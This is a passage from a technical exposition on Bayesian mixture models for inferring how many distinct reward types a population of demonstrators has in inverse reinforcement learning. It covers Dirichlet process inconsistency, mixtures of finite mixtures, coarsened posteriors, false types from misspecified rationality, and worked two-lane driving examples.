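- alternative partitions with their weights, if the posterior has more than one mode;
- each group's size, its normalized reward with intervals, the method of normalization, and its predicted behavior in a few important situations.

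## Interpreting the number of types as data accumulate

A method is consistent for the number of types if the posterior probability of the true number tends to 1 as the data grow. The model is correct if members of a type share exactly the same reward and follow the assumed likelihood. Under a correct model, a DP mixture can be consistent when the same demonstrators each supply more data, but it is generally inconsistent when more demonstrators join and $\alpha$ is fixed.

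Extra recordings from the same people add data per unit if each person has one label. If each trajectory has its own label, they add units instead, and the number of types behaves as if more demonstrators had joined. In that case, only longer trajectories add data per unit.

### Why one true type becomes several clusters

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, fitted a DP mixture to draws from a single standard normal distribution. The model had the correct variance, a standard normal base distribution and $\alpha = 1$. They proved that the posterior probability of exactly one cluster tends to 0 as the sample grows. The number of clusters under the prior also grows with the sample, but they do not consider this the main cause. The DP strongly favors a few tiny clusters, and the data do little to rule them out.

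The idea of the proof also applies to drivers. Suppose $n$ drivers all have the same left-lane reward, and compare the grouping that keeps everyone together with those that set $k$ drivers apart. Any particular set of $k$ drivers is an improbable choice, but there are many such sets. Adding them up gives total prior odds, against a single group, of

$$\alpha\,\frac{n}{k(n-k)} \approx \frac{\alpha}{k} \quad \text{when } n \text{ is much larger than } k.$$

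With $\alpha = 1$ and 1,000 drivers, the prior odds of setting one particular driver apart are 1 to 999. But any of the 1,000 could be that driver, so the odds of setting exactly one driver apart are almost exactly even.

With so many drivers, the model has learned the shared reward $r_0$ almost perfectly. Setting apart a group with data $x$ therefore multiplies the marginal likelihood by about $m(x)/P(x \mid r_0)$. For drivers who really do have reward $r_0$, the average of this ratio is

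$$\sum_x P(x \mid r_0)\,\frac{m(x)}{P(x \mid r_0)} = \sum_x m(x) = 1.$$

Suppose each driver makes 10 choices, the true reward difference is 2, and the base distribution has a standard deviation of 2. Keeping left nine times is about a quarter as probable under a separate type as under the left-lane type. Keeping left five times is about 24 times as probable under a separate type, but only about 3 in 1,000 left-lane drivers do this by chance. The expected ratio of these probabilities for a left-lane driver is exactly 1, because the rare large ratios offset the many small ones.

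The posterior odds of setting $k$ drivers apart therefore stay near $\alpha/k$ for every small $k$. Summing over group sizes gives $\alpha(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots)$, which grows without limit as $n$ grows, but very slowly. At $\alpha = 1$, all group sizes up to 100 together give odds of 5.2 to 1.

Miller and Harrison also proved a weaker result that holds for any data with a finite mean, even if all the observations are identical. For example, if every observation is 0, the limiting probability of one cluster is below 74%.

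### Other priors with the same problem

Before these results, population geneticists had already used DP mixtures to count populations of wild animals, including impalas, which have two known subspecies. Miller and Harrison's 2014 paper shows that the difficulty is general. For Pitman–Yor mixtures with a discount from 0 up to 1, which include the DP, the posterior probability of the true number does not tend to 1. The proof needs two conditions:

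- Splitting off one unit makes a partition at most about $n$ times less probable under the prior.
- For a fixed fraction of the units, splitting one off lowers the marginal likelihood by no more than a constant factor.

Any of about $n$ units can be split off into its own cluster, so groupings with one extra cluster always keep some of the posterior probability. The theorem does not establish whether the number of clusters grows without limit or settles into a stable distribution.

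*Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues, 2022) extends the inconsistency result to Gibbs-type processes, a family that includes the Dirichlet and Pitman–Yor processes. It also proves the result for several finite mixtures with more components than the population has, so setting a generous cap on the number of types does not solve the problem.

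In their simulation, the data came from three normal components and the model allowed up to ten. The table gives the posterior mean number of clusters for three values of the Dirichlet parameter, which is $\alpha/K$ in the finite form of the Dirichlet process.

| Observations | Parameter 0.01 | Parameter 1 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 3.04 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| 2,000 | 3.07 | 8.1 | 9.99 |
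| 20,000 | 3.01 | 8.7 | about 10 |

At 0.01, the count stays close to three throughout, although the inconsistency theorem still applies. A theorem by Rousseau and Mengersen, which Alamichel and colleagues discuss, helps explain this. The surplus components' shares shrink to zero if the Dirichlet parameter is less than half the number of values that define a component, but if it is greater, surplus components can duplicate a real one and take part of its share. Five values define each normal component here, so the threshold is 2.5.

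### The extra clusters hold few people

Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, gives a more encouraging account of the same model. Ascolani proved that when the population has $K$ components and $\alpha$ is fixed above some threshold, the number of clusters grows in proportion to $\alpha \log n$, as it does under the prior. But for any fixed $\alpha$, the share of observations outside the $K$ largest clusters shrinks at nearly the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$.

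If the share were exactly $1/\sqrt{n}$, the extra clusters would hold 10 of 100 demonstrators (10%) or 100 of 10,000 (1%). Ascolani argues that the data determine the mixture down to shares of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the prior largely determines anything finer, including the number of clusters.

The same paper shows that, for truncated variational fits, any truncation level of at least $K$ is enough to estimate the population shares and the parameters at nearly the best possible rate. But reproducing the full posterior over groupings takes a number of types that grows like $\log n$. A truncated fit may therefore produce fewer tiny clusters than MCMC while estimating the main types just as well.

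These theorems cover smooth location families, in which the components have the same shape and differ only in position. Ascolani conjectures that Pitman–Yor mixtures behave similarly, except that the number of clusters grows like $n^d$, where $d$ is the discount.

### When a prior on α restores consistency

Most analysts put a prior on $\alpha$ instead of fixing it. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* that this can make the DP mixture consistent in settings where it is inconsistent for every fixed $\alpha$. When the data support few clusters, the posterior for $\alpha$ moves toward zero, which makes extra clusters less probable.

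In the one-type example, the odds of setting one driver apart were about $\alpha$. With a prior on $\alpha$, they are about the average of $\alpha$ given a single cluster. For a wide uniform prior, this average is about 0.2 with 100 drivers and 0.1 with 10,000. The improvement is slow because the average falls only in proportion to $1/\log n$.

The theorem has strict conditions:

- The prior on $\alpha$ has a density that behaves like a power of $\alpha$ near zero, and large values are sufficiently rare. A uniform prior on a bounded interval qualifies. A Gamma prior needs a high enough rate, and in one worked example the proof requires a rate of at least 38.
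- The components form a location family on a bounded range, such as uniform distributions of equal width.
- The true components do not overlap at all.
- The component model is exactly right.

The bounded range matters because a uniform component in the wrong position predicts some values that the true component never produces, so the penalty for setting a group apart grows with its size. The Boltzmann likelihood, however, gives every feasible trajectory a positive probability under every reward, so the average ratio stays at 1 for groups of any size. The sum over group sizes then grows while the average $\alpha$ shrinks, and the theorem does not establish which effect is larger. A prior on $\alpha$ is still sensible for reward types but does not guarantee a consistent count.

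Alamichel and colleagues tried two related remedies in their ten-component model. They lowered $\alpha$ as the sample grew, to keep the prior mean count fixed, and they put a Gamma prior on $\alpha$. Both gave counts close to three even in large samples, although no theorem covers either.

### Mixtures of finite mixtures

A mixture of finite mixtures (MFM) puts a prior directly on the number of types in the population. Consider the prior odds that one driver is alone and the rest form one group, rather than all $n$ drivers forming one group. With $\lambda = 1$ and the earlier geometric prior with mean 10, these odds, summed over all choices of that driver, are about $1.8/n$. They are about 0.02 for 100 drivers and keep falling as more drivers join, compared with even odds for the CRP with $\alpha = 1$.

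Guha, Ho and Nguyen (2019) proved in *On posterior contraction of parameters and interpretability in Bayesian mixture modeling* that the MFM posterior concentrates on the true number of components. The result assumes that the parameters lie in a bounded region where the base distribution's density never gets close to zero, and that the prior allows every positive whole number of components. It also assumes that the likelihood is smooth and identifiable, so that different mixtures predict different data. If the component model is wrong, the posterior may not concentrate on the true number.

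*Panel data models with randomly generated groups* (Florens and Simoni, 2025) extends the approach to repeated economic measurements of the same people, firms or countries. Its theory allows the number of measurements per unit to stay fixed while the number of units grows. In simulations, the model recovered well-separated groups almost perfectly, and more measurements per unit helped when groups nearly overlapped.

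In data on income and democracy across countries, the model found a single group at first, but four once it included additional variables. Even with a consistent prior, the number of groups depends on what the model already explains.

### Merging and removing types after the fit

Guha and colleagues offer a remedy for analysts who have already fitted a DP mixture. Their merge-truncate-merge algorithm takes one posterior sample of types and shares, along with two settings. The distance $\omega$ reflects how precisely the posterior locates the types, and the constant $c$ controls how strictly the algorithm removes them. An exponent $r \ge 1$ comes from the measure of distance between mixtures. The steps are:

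1. Put the types in random order, with larger types more likely to come early. Merge each type into an earlier one if their parameters are within $\omega$ of each other.
2. Mark for removal every type whose share is at most $(c\omega)^r$.
3. Go through the remaining types from largest to smallest. Mark a type for removal if its share, multiplied by its distance from a larger remaining type to the power $r$, is at most $(c\omega)^r$.
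4. Give the share of each marked type to the nearest remaining type, and count the types that are left.

Suppose a sample from the two-lane model has five types and the analyst sets $\omega = 0.2$, $c = 1$ and $r = 2$, so the cutoff is 0.04.

| Reward difference | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | Remains |
| −2.0 | 36% | Remains |
| 1.9 | 8% | Merges with 2.0, which came earlier in the random order |
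| 1.2 | 5% | Goes in step 3, since $0.05 \times 0.8^2 = 0.032$ |
| 4.0 | 1% | Goes in step 2 |

The result is two types, with shares of 64% and 36%. Repeating this for every posterior sample gives a new posterior for the number of types. Guha and colleagues proved that it concentrates on the true number for any positive $c$, as long as $\omega$ shrinks slightly more slowly than the posterior's error.

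In a finite sample, the choice of $c$ still matters. In the example, the algorithm returns two types for values of $c$ from about 0.9 to just under 3, but three at $c = 0.5$ and one at $c = 3$. At $c = 4$, it removes every type. Alamichel and colleagues extended the guarantee to some Pitman–Yor mixtures and to finite mixtures with surplus components. They suggest trying many values of $c$ and looking for a range over which the count stays constant. For blood measurements from 190 people, this usually gave two groups, the number they assumed was correct based on an earlier MFM analysis. But at the smallest Dirichlet parameter they tried, the count jumped from three to one.

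Before applying the algorithm to reward types, the analyst should put the reward weights in a comparable form, as they would before averaging them, or measure distances between predicted action probabilities instead. The analyst also needs a value for $\omega$, but the rates in these papers were derived for simpler likelihoods. The algorithm is best used here as a sensitivity check.

### Which results apply to rewards

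Every positive result requires that different types behave differently. If two rewards differ only by potential shaping, or only in unreachable states, they cannot be told apart, however many demonstrators are observed. The true number of types therefore has to mean the number that can be distinguished by behavior.

Types must behave differently for the data to identify them, but that is not always enough. In the earlier example with one pairwise answer per person, a mixture of two opposite types can look exactly like a single indifferent type. Wei and Nguyen (2020), in *Convergence of de Finetti's mixing measure in latent structure models*, cite a general result that the data can identify any mixture of $k$ distinguishable types if each person supplies at least $2k-1$ independent observations from the same distribution. Ten independent lane choices per driver are therefore enough for up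 to five types. Steps within a trajectory are not independent, since each action affects the next state, but separate recordings from the same starting distribution can be.

| Result | Main requirement | Application to reward types |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent count at fixed $\alpha$ | Enough units cost little to split off | Covers fixed-length trajectories in a finite MDP |
| Consistency with a prior on $\alpha$ | Bounded components that do not overlap | Does not cover the Boltzmann likelihood |
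| Logarithmic growth, with a vanishing share in extra clusters | A smooth location family | Plausible but unproved |
| Consistency of the MFM | A smooth, identifiable likelihood and bounded parameters | Needs a limit on the number of types and a smooth planner |
| Merge-truncate-merge | A known rate of learning for the types | The analyst has to supply the rate |

The first row follows because a finite MDP allows only finitely many trajectories of a given length. Miller and Harrison's second condition then holds if the model gives every such trajectory a positive probability. This finiteness also limits the MFM result, since a finite set of possible records can identify only a limited number of types. Soft value iteration can provide the smoothness that the MFM result needs.

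### More data from the same people

When the number of people is fixed, there are finitely many ways to group them, and the prior probabilities of these groupings do not change as the recordings get longer. The extra prior weight that the DP gives to tiny clusters is therefore a constant factor, which enough data can overcome.

Pan, Hu and Shen (2020), in *Identifying latent groups in spatial panel data using a Markov random field*, proved that as repeated measurements accumulate over time at a fixed number of places, the posterior probability of the true partition tends to 1, given identifiable parameters and a suitable rate of learning. Their priors start from an ordinary prior on partitions, such as the CRP or an MFM, and add a bonus for grouping neighbors.

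Their proof distinguishes partitions that only split true groups from those that merge members of different groups. For reward types, merging errors disappear much faster than splitting errors. The table shows the odds of two types against one for two drivers, with $\alpha = 1$ and a base standard deviation of 2. Each driver picks their favored lane in exactly 88% of choices.

| Choices per driver | Both favor the left lane | One favors left, the other right |
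|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 to 8 | more than $10^{27}$ to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 to 24 | far higher still |
| 10,000 | 1 to 76 | far higher still |

Each tenfold increase in data divides the odds of a false split by only about 3. If the data informed six reward weights, the factor would be about 1,000. An analyst with moderately long recordings can therefore be more confident that two clearly different drivers have different types than that two similar drivers share a type.

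The count in this case is the number of types among the people observed. Longer recordings do not reveal types that nobody in the study has, or how common each type is in the population. Wei and Nguyen showed that, when the number of types is known, estimates of the type parameters become more precise as the total amount of data grows, but estimates of the population shares improve only as the number of people grows. If a type makes up 30% of the population, its share in a random sample of 20 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, however long the recordings are.

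### Reading the count by cluster shares

If there are few people and each supplies a great deal of data, the analyst can read the posterior count directly, as the number of types in that group. With many units and limited data on each, the sizes of the clusters are more informative than their number. Ascolani's result suggests a rule for a DP mixture of $n$ labeled units:

1. In each posterior sample, order the clusters by size. Remove the smallest ones for as long as the total share removed is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, and count those that remain.
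2. Repeat with half and with twice that allowance, since the theorem gives a rate and not an exact cutoff. Report the posterior for the remaining count under all three.
3. Fit the model again to a random half of the units. Real types should keep roughly the same shares, while the extra clusters' combined share should be larger in the smaller sample.
4. Fit an MFM with the same likelihood and base distribution. If its count differs from the remaining count, report both.

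For the 53,757 Irish college applicants, the allowance is 0.43%, or about 232 people. The rule removes all the small clusters from the Plackett–Luce grouping that Caron and colleagues reported and leaves the 25 large ones.

The rule is much less useful in small studies. For the 12 *Mario Bros.* runs, it would allow the removal of up to three runs, which is all the data from one player. The number of clusters would fall from five to three, although the four players had different aims. In a study of that size, the analyst should count every cluster and report its size.

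## Checking for false types caused by a wrong model of rationality

The consistency results for long recordings and for the MFM assume a correct model, but real demonstrators rarely match one exactly. A mixture can fit the resulting errors by adding types, so some of its types may reflect differences in care, foresight or circumstances among people who want the same thing.

### Careful and careless demonstrators

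As noted earlier, doubling a reward has the same effect on the Boltzmann likelihood as doubling $\eta$. Multiplying both sides of the Bellman equation by $b$ shows that this holds for any positive constant $b$:

$$\eta\, Q^*(s,a;\, b\,r) = (b\,\eta)\, Q^*(s,a;\, r).$$

Scaling the reward is also equivalent to scaling the rationality parameter under soft value iteration. If a demonstrator has reward $r$ and rationality $\eta_i$ but the analyst fixes $\eta$ at $\eta_0$, the best-fitting reward is $(\eta_i/\eta_0)\,r$. Two people with the same reward $r$ and true $\eta$ values of 1 and 10, fitted at $\eta = 5$, therefore appear to have rewards $0.2r$ and $2r$. With enough data, the mixture will assign them to different types.

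Suppose both drivers in the two-lane problem value the left lane 0.2 more than the right. The careless one keeps left 55% of the time and the careful one 88%. If we assume $\eta = 5$ for both, their apparent reward differences are 0.04 and 0.4. After 50 choices each, fitting two rewards instead of one is expected to raise the log-likelihood by about 7 nats (natural-log units), a likelihood ratio of more than 1,000 to 1.

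### Errors that change more than the scale

False types like these are easy to recognize because one reward is a multiple of the other. Other errors change the ratios between the weights.

Suppose that at $\eta = 1$ a driver's reward favors avoiding a collision by 5 and staying in her preferred lane by 1. A second driver has the same reward, but her attention lapses and she acts at random in a tenth of her decisions. She stays in the preferred lane 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the first driver, and avoids collisions 94% of the time, compared with 99.3%. The Boltzmann likelihood fits her choices best with values of 2.8 for collisions and 0.9 for lanes, so she seems to care about collisions only about three times as much as about lanes, when the true ratio is five.

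**Planning horizon.** Suppose braking gives a reward of −1 now and lets a driver pass a slow car three steps later, for a reward of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, braking is worthwhile, since $2 \times 0.9^3 - 1 = 0.46$. For a short-sighted driver with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5, the value of braking is $2 \times 0.5^3 - 1 = -0.75$, so she usually stays behind. If the analyst assumes 0.9 for everyone, and her other choices show that her reward for braking is −1, the fit has to lower her reward for passing from 2 to 0.34, which makes her look like a driver who doesn't mind going slowly.

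**Mistaken beliefs.** A driver who underestimates her stopping distance will hit more cars, and the fit will show a weaker dislike of collisions.

Leaving a rule out of the MDP can create false types, much as leaving out the road-width feature could split drivers into a fast type and a slow type in the earlier example. If the law bars trucks from the left lane and the MDP does not include that law, truck drivers will look like people who prefer the right lane.

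### Label bias

The next error comes from the form of the likelihood. Suppose a driver can take a main road or a side road that later splits into two routes, and all three routes have the same total reward. Choi and Kim's likelihood compares actions one at a time, so it gives the main road a probability of 1/2 and each side route 1/4. In *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, Arora, Banerjee and Doshi object to this dependence on the number of choice points, which they call label bias. They build instead on the distribution over whole decision sequences from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues' *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which gives each route a probability of 1/3.

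For example, suppose the side road splits into two routes in one town and eight in another. Drivers who choose among whole routes and have no preference take the side road 2/3 of the time in the first town and 8/9 in the second. Under the action-by-action likelihood with $\eta = 5$, these frequencies imply an extra reward for the side road of $(\ln 2)/5 = 0.14$ in the first town and $(\ln 8)/5 = 0.42$ in the second. The model could then fit a separate type to each town, even though no driver prefers either road.

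But the whole-route model is wrong if drivers decide at each junction. They would then take the side road half the time in both towns, and an analyst using the whole-route model would wrongly infer that they dislike it, again more strongly in the second town. The analyst should fit both likelihoods and be suspicious of any type that appears under only one. The onion-sorting experiment does not show which likelihood is better, because the maximum entropy method and Choi and Kim's method also differed in clustering.

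### Small differences within a type

Even with the right behavior model, people of the same type will not have identical rewards. Suppose a large group of drivers has a reward difference of 2 between the lanes, and another driver has a difference of 1.6. She keeps left 83% of the time instead of 88%. Most analysts would regard her as the same type, but the group's reward fits her choices worse than her own reward does, by about 0.01 nats per decision.

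This loss is proportional to the number of decisions $H$. The penalty for giving her a separate reward, which comes from averaging over the base distribution, grows only like $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln H$ for each weight the data inform. The table gives both in nats.

| Decisions by this driver | Gain from a separate reward | Approximate penalty, one weight | Approximate penalty, six weights |
|---|---|---|---|
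| 200 | 2 | 2.6 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 3.8 | 23 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 5.0 | 30 |

The CRP adds a further penalty of 3.9 nats if $\alpha = 1$ and the group has 49 other members. The driver is very likely to have her own type by 2,000 decisions with one weight, or by about 4,000 with six. Miller and Dunson (2019), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, describe the same imbalance in model selection generally.

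Longer recordings made a false split less probable for drivers with identical rewards, but they eventually make a split almost certain for drivers whose rewards differ slightly. If preferences vary continuously, the number of types will approach the number of people as the recordings get longer.

### Why a prior on the count does not help

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved a general result for more and more units. They studied mixtures with a prior on the number of components, including the MFM, and assumed that the data do not come from any finite mixture of the model's components. The posterior probability of every finite number of components then tends to 0. The theorem has two main conditions:

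- Mixtures of the model's components can approximate the true distribution as closely as desired, and the prior gives some probability to these close approximations.
- The components vary continuously with their parameters, different finite mixtures give different distributions, and extreme parameter values give extremely flat or extremely concentrated components.

The proof relies on the posterior concentrating on distributions close to the true one as data accumulate. For any given $k$, mixtures with at most $k$ components are all at least some fixed distance from the true distribution, so their posterior probability goes to zero.

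A prior on the number of types cannot prevent false types, because its effect stays the same size while the evidence for them grows with the data. If a prior makes each additional type a million times less probable, it subtracts 13.8 nats from the log posterior for each one, which a misfit of 0.01 nats per decision outweighs after about 1,400 decisions. An upper limit on the number of components does not solve the problem either, since the posterior typically concentrates on the limit.

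In one simulation, Cai and colleagues drew 99% of the data from two normal components and 1% from a distribution with a different shape. The estimated number of components still increased with the sample size. With gene measurements from 3,008 mouse brain cells, the estimate matched the accepted number of cell types in a subset of 100 cells but kept increasing in larger subsets.

Cai and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds for DP mixtures. It also does not apply directly to fixed-length trajectories in a finite MDP, because such data can identify only a limited number of types. The number of types could still rise until adding more no longer improves the fit, and with 40-step trajectories that number could be very large.

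### A personal rationality parameter and normalized rewards

The most direct way to handle differences in care is to give each demonstrator their own $\eta_i$ and fix the length of every reward vector at 1. Both changes are necessary, because the data cannot determine the scale of a type's reward if only the personal $\eta_i$ is added. If rewards are normalized but $\eta$ is still shared, the model cannot represent a careless person by a short reward vector. It may then move weight onto features that rarely affect behavior, creating a false type whose reward vector points in a different direction.

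The $\eta_i$ should also share a population prior, so that people with little data get values near the average. *PEBS* tests a similar adjustment for 1,394 people who rated chatbot responses. It uses a slope and an offset for each person to convert the reward model's score to that person's rating scale. Fitting these separately for each person reduced prediction error by 7.0% compared with a common scale, and pulling them toward the average increased the reduction to 8.6%. The slopes accounted for the smaller part of the gain, so this is only modest evidence that differences in scale matter. A positive slope doesn't change how a person ranks the responses, so a difference in slope alone is a poor reason to infer a different type.

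*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that analysts often impose a constraint on rewards learned from pairwise comparisons. If the constraint fixes only the average reward at zero, it leaves the scale of the rewards free, so careful and careless annotators with the same tastes can still form separate clusters.

Optimal Q-values do not depend on $\eta_i$, so updating $\eta_i$ needs no planner calls. Q-values from soft value iteration do depend on it, so with 100 people and four types, evaluating one set of $\eta_i$ values could take up to 400 calls.

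This remedy merges any real types that differ only in how strongly they hold the same preferences. In the two-lane problem, a reward of length 1 can favor only the left lane or the right, so drivers who barely care about lanes can't have a separate type. When a person acts almost at random, $\eta_i$ is close to zero, so every type fits about equally well and the CRP usually assigns the person to the largest cluster. A small type whose members are careless could therefore disappear.

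A personal $\eta_i$ does not correct for lapses or short horizons. The analyst can add a personal lapse rate with little extra computation, but a personal discount factor requires planning separately for each value. The discount factor may also be impossible to estimate. In the braking example, a short-sighted driver behaves exactly like a patient one who values passing at 0.34. Unless the data include payoffs at several delays, allowing personal discount factors could merge two real types.

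### Allowing variation within a type

In the economists' mixture of normals, each person has their own reward, so the driver with a difference of 1.6 can stay in a group centered on 2 no matter how long her recording is.

A skewed group may take several normal components to fit, so one solution is to build each type from several of them. In *Identifying Mixtures of Mixtures Using Bayesian Estimation*, this approach generally estimated the number of clusters in benchmark data better than an ordinary mixture of normals. *From here to infinity* describes a harder test with measurements of 7,932 cells, which experts had sorted into four groups. A model that used up to 15 normals per group found all four and misclassified 3% of the cells. Models with a single skewed component per group still needed many components, so allowing for skewness alone may not be enough.

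These studies measured the cells directly, whereas an analyst studying rewards needs long recordings to learn how people vary within a type. The prior on that variation will strongly affect the number of types found, and a prior that allows too much variation will merge real types. For example, two equally common groups with normally distributed rewards and the same standard deviation form a single peak if their means are no more than two standard deviations apart. If the standard deviation is 0.5, groups centered on 2 and 1.2 would look like one type with more variation.

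### Coarsening the posterior

Miller and Dunson's method keeps the simple model but tolerates a limited amount of misfit. Ordinary Bayesian inference conditions on the model producing exactly the observed data. A coarsened posterior instead conditions on the model producing data *close* to those observed. If KL divergence measures closeness and the tolerance has an exponential prior with mean $1/a$, a good approximation is to raise the likelihood to the power

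$$\zeta = \frac{a}{a+n},$$

where $n$ is the sample size. (Miller and Dunson write $\alpha$ for $a$.) The data then carry about as much weight as $n\zeta$ observations, which is always less than $a$. Miller and Dunson (2015), in an earlier version of the paper, derive the same form for models of one variable given another, such as actions given states.

For long recordings, a natural adaptation is to raise each person's likelihood to the power $a/(a+H_i)$, where $H_i$ is their number of decisions, in both the label and the reward updates. Lowering $\eta$ instead would change the best-fitting reward. An average tolerance of 0.01 nats per decision corresponds to $a = 100$. For the driver with 2,000 decisions, this reduces the 20 nats in favor of a separate type to 0.95, and at the same rate of deviation the total would stay below 1 however long the recording. The limit applies to each person,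 so many people with similar small deviations could still produce an extra type. This adaptation still needs testing on demonstrators with known rewards.

Miller and Dunson tested the original method on measurements of blood cells from transplant patients. In one data set of 23,377 cells, an expert had identified three populations, but the standard posterior typically had 13 clusters that each held more than 2% of the cells. They chose $a = 200$ using six data sets with expert labels and tested it on six others, using a score that measures agreement with the expert and is 1 for a perfect match.

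| Test data set | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard posterior | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Coarsened posterior | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

This is strong evidence that coarsening can remove false clusters, but its main risk is that it can also merge real populations. The tolerance that suited the other patients probably did so in data set 7, where raising $a$ to 500 increased the score from 0.67 to 0.94.

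A study of reward types has no expert labels for choosing $a$. Without such labels, Miller and Dunson fit the model at many values of $a$ and plot the fit against the number of clusters holding more than 2% of the data. If the fit rises steeply, then levels off while the count keeps growing, they choose the value at the bend. If there is no bend, they suggest using the standard posterior. Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2022) proved that a well-chosen power can bring the posterior closer to the one a correct model would give, but their result concerns parameter estimates, not the number of types. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) combines coarsening with flexible components.

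Too much coarsening biases the number of types downward and makes credible intervals too wide. It can also hide a real type however much data is collected. Suppose one driver keeps left 60% of the time and everyone else is indifferent. Each of her choices provides 0.02 nats of evidence for a separate type, so at $a = 100$ the total can never exceed 2 nats, or about 7 to 1.

Changing only the summary takes less work. In a later review, also called *Bayesian cluster analysis*, Wade (2023) fitted a DP mixture of normals to points spread evenly over a disc, which should count as one cluster. The most probable number of clusters depended heavily on $\alpha$. The most probable partition had a single cluster in almost all of 50 simulated data sets, and the VI estimate had between one and four. However, the most probable partition tends to have too few clusters when the real ones overlap.

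### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check draws rewards and labels from the posterior, simulates new behavior from them, and compares it with the real data. The analyst has to choose the comparisons carefully, because false types can make an incorrect model fit well. A mixture with a separate "slow" type, for example, will reproduce the short-sighted driver's behavior in the situations used for fitting.

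For reward types, four checks are especially useful:

1. **Compare error rates at different stakes.** Group the decisions by how much better the best action is than the alternatives. If people make many more costly mistakes than the simulations do, lapses or mistaken beliefs are likely.
2. **Compare people within a type.** For ten drivers with 200 choices each and an 88% chance of keeping left, the simulated shares should have a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. An observed value of 5 would mean that the type contains real variation.
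3. **Merge two suspect types and repeat the checks.** If the merged model fails only on how consistently people act, the extra type may reflect care rather than goals. If it fails on which outcomes people pursue, the case for two types is stronger.
4. **Predict behavior in a new situation.** Suppose passing now pays off after one step instead of three. The short-sighted driver will brake 50% of the time, since $2 \times 0.5 - 1 = 0$. The false "slow" type predicts 33%. Over 100 choices, the difference is more than three standard deviations.

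The fourth check is the most informative, but it requires data from a situation where the explanations predict different behavior, and the analyst may need to run a new experiment to get it. The first three reuse the data used to fit the model, which makes them less likely to reveal a problem. A failed check may not identify the cause. The analyst should not merge two types just because the merged model passes, since a real type with three members out of 100 may have almost no effect on the overall averages. The checks should therefore include the behavior of those three people separately.

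## Judging whether a small group could have been found

A mixture can also miss a real type. If a study of 100 drivers reports a single type, the result means little unless the model could have separated, say, five drivers with a different reward. The prior determines how much evidence the model would have needed to separate them.

### The prior odds of a split

Each cluster of $n$ people contributes a factor $\alpha (n-1)!$ to the CRP's partition probability. The prior odds of splitting one specified set of $m$ people from a cluster of $N$ are therefore the same factor as in the acceptance rule for split-merge moves:

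$$\alpha\,\frac{(m-1)!\,(N-m-1)!}{(N-1)!}.$$

For $N = 100$, $m = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the prior odds of the split against a single cluster are $24/(99 \times 98 \times 97 \times 96 \times 95)$, or about 2.8 in a billion. The split must raise the log marginal likelihood by 19.7 nats to match the single cluster's posterior probability. With $\alpha = 10$, the required increase is still 17.4 nats.

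The penalty falls as the small group grows. When a person moves to a new cluster that already has $j$ people, the prior odds of the move are $j$ to the number of others who stay behind. The first two members of the small group each need about 4.6 nats of evidence, but the fifth needs only 3.2.

The prior odds that some five-person type exists, against a single cluster, are 0.21. This is the sum of the odds for each of the roughly 75 million ways to choose five people from 100, which are 2.8 in a billion per set. Of the 19.7-nat penalty on a specific set, 1.6 nats are for the existence of a group of five and 18.1 are for identifying its members. The 1.6-nat penalty applies before anyone has looked at the data. Afterward, only the sets that fit well matter, which are the true five and a few near misses, such as four of them without the fifth.

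The same distinction helps tell a real small group from the tiny extra clusters that a DP mixture produces. A real group keeps roughly the same members across posterior samples, while the members of an extra cluster change. This check matters because the earlier rule for counting types by their shares allows removing clusters that hold up to 10% of 100 people, which would delete a correctly identified group of five.

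### Pitman–Yor favors single people, not small groups

For a Pitman–Yor process, which takes a discount $d$ from every cluster, the partition formula in Miller and Harrison gives odds of

$$(\theta + dK_+)\,\frac{(1-d)_{m-1}\,(1-d)_{N-m-1}}{(1-d)_{N-1}}, \qquad (x)_j = x(x+1)\cdots(x+j-1),$$

where $K_+$ is the number of clusters before the split. The table compares the two priors for a single cluster of 100 people, with $\alpha = 1$ for the CRP and $d = 0.5$ and $\theta = 1$ for Pitman–Yor.

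| People split off | CRP, one specified set | Pitman–Yor, one specified set | CRP, any set of that size | Pitman–Yor, any set of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0101 | 0.0152 | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| 2 | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $7.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 5 | $2.8 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 10 | $6.4 \times 10^{-15}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.11 | 0.03 |

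A Pitman–Yor prior makes it easier than the CRP does to split off one person, but harder to split off two or more. For a group of five, the evidence needed rises from 19.7 nats under the CRP to 20.6 under Pitman–Yor. The Pitman–Yor odds of a split increase with the number of clusters already present, and for a group of five they exceed the CRP's once there are six clusters.

Wallach and colleagues give formulas for the expected number of clusters of each size. At these settings, the expected number of single-person clusters among 100 people is one under the CRP and about 11 under Pitman–Yor. The expected number of clusters of five is 0.2 under the CRP and about 0.6 under Pitman–Yor. More than half of the Pitman–Yor clusters have only one member, so an analyst who switches to Pitman–Yor to find a rare type will mostly get more isolated people.

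### From nats to demonstrations

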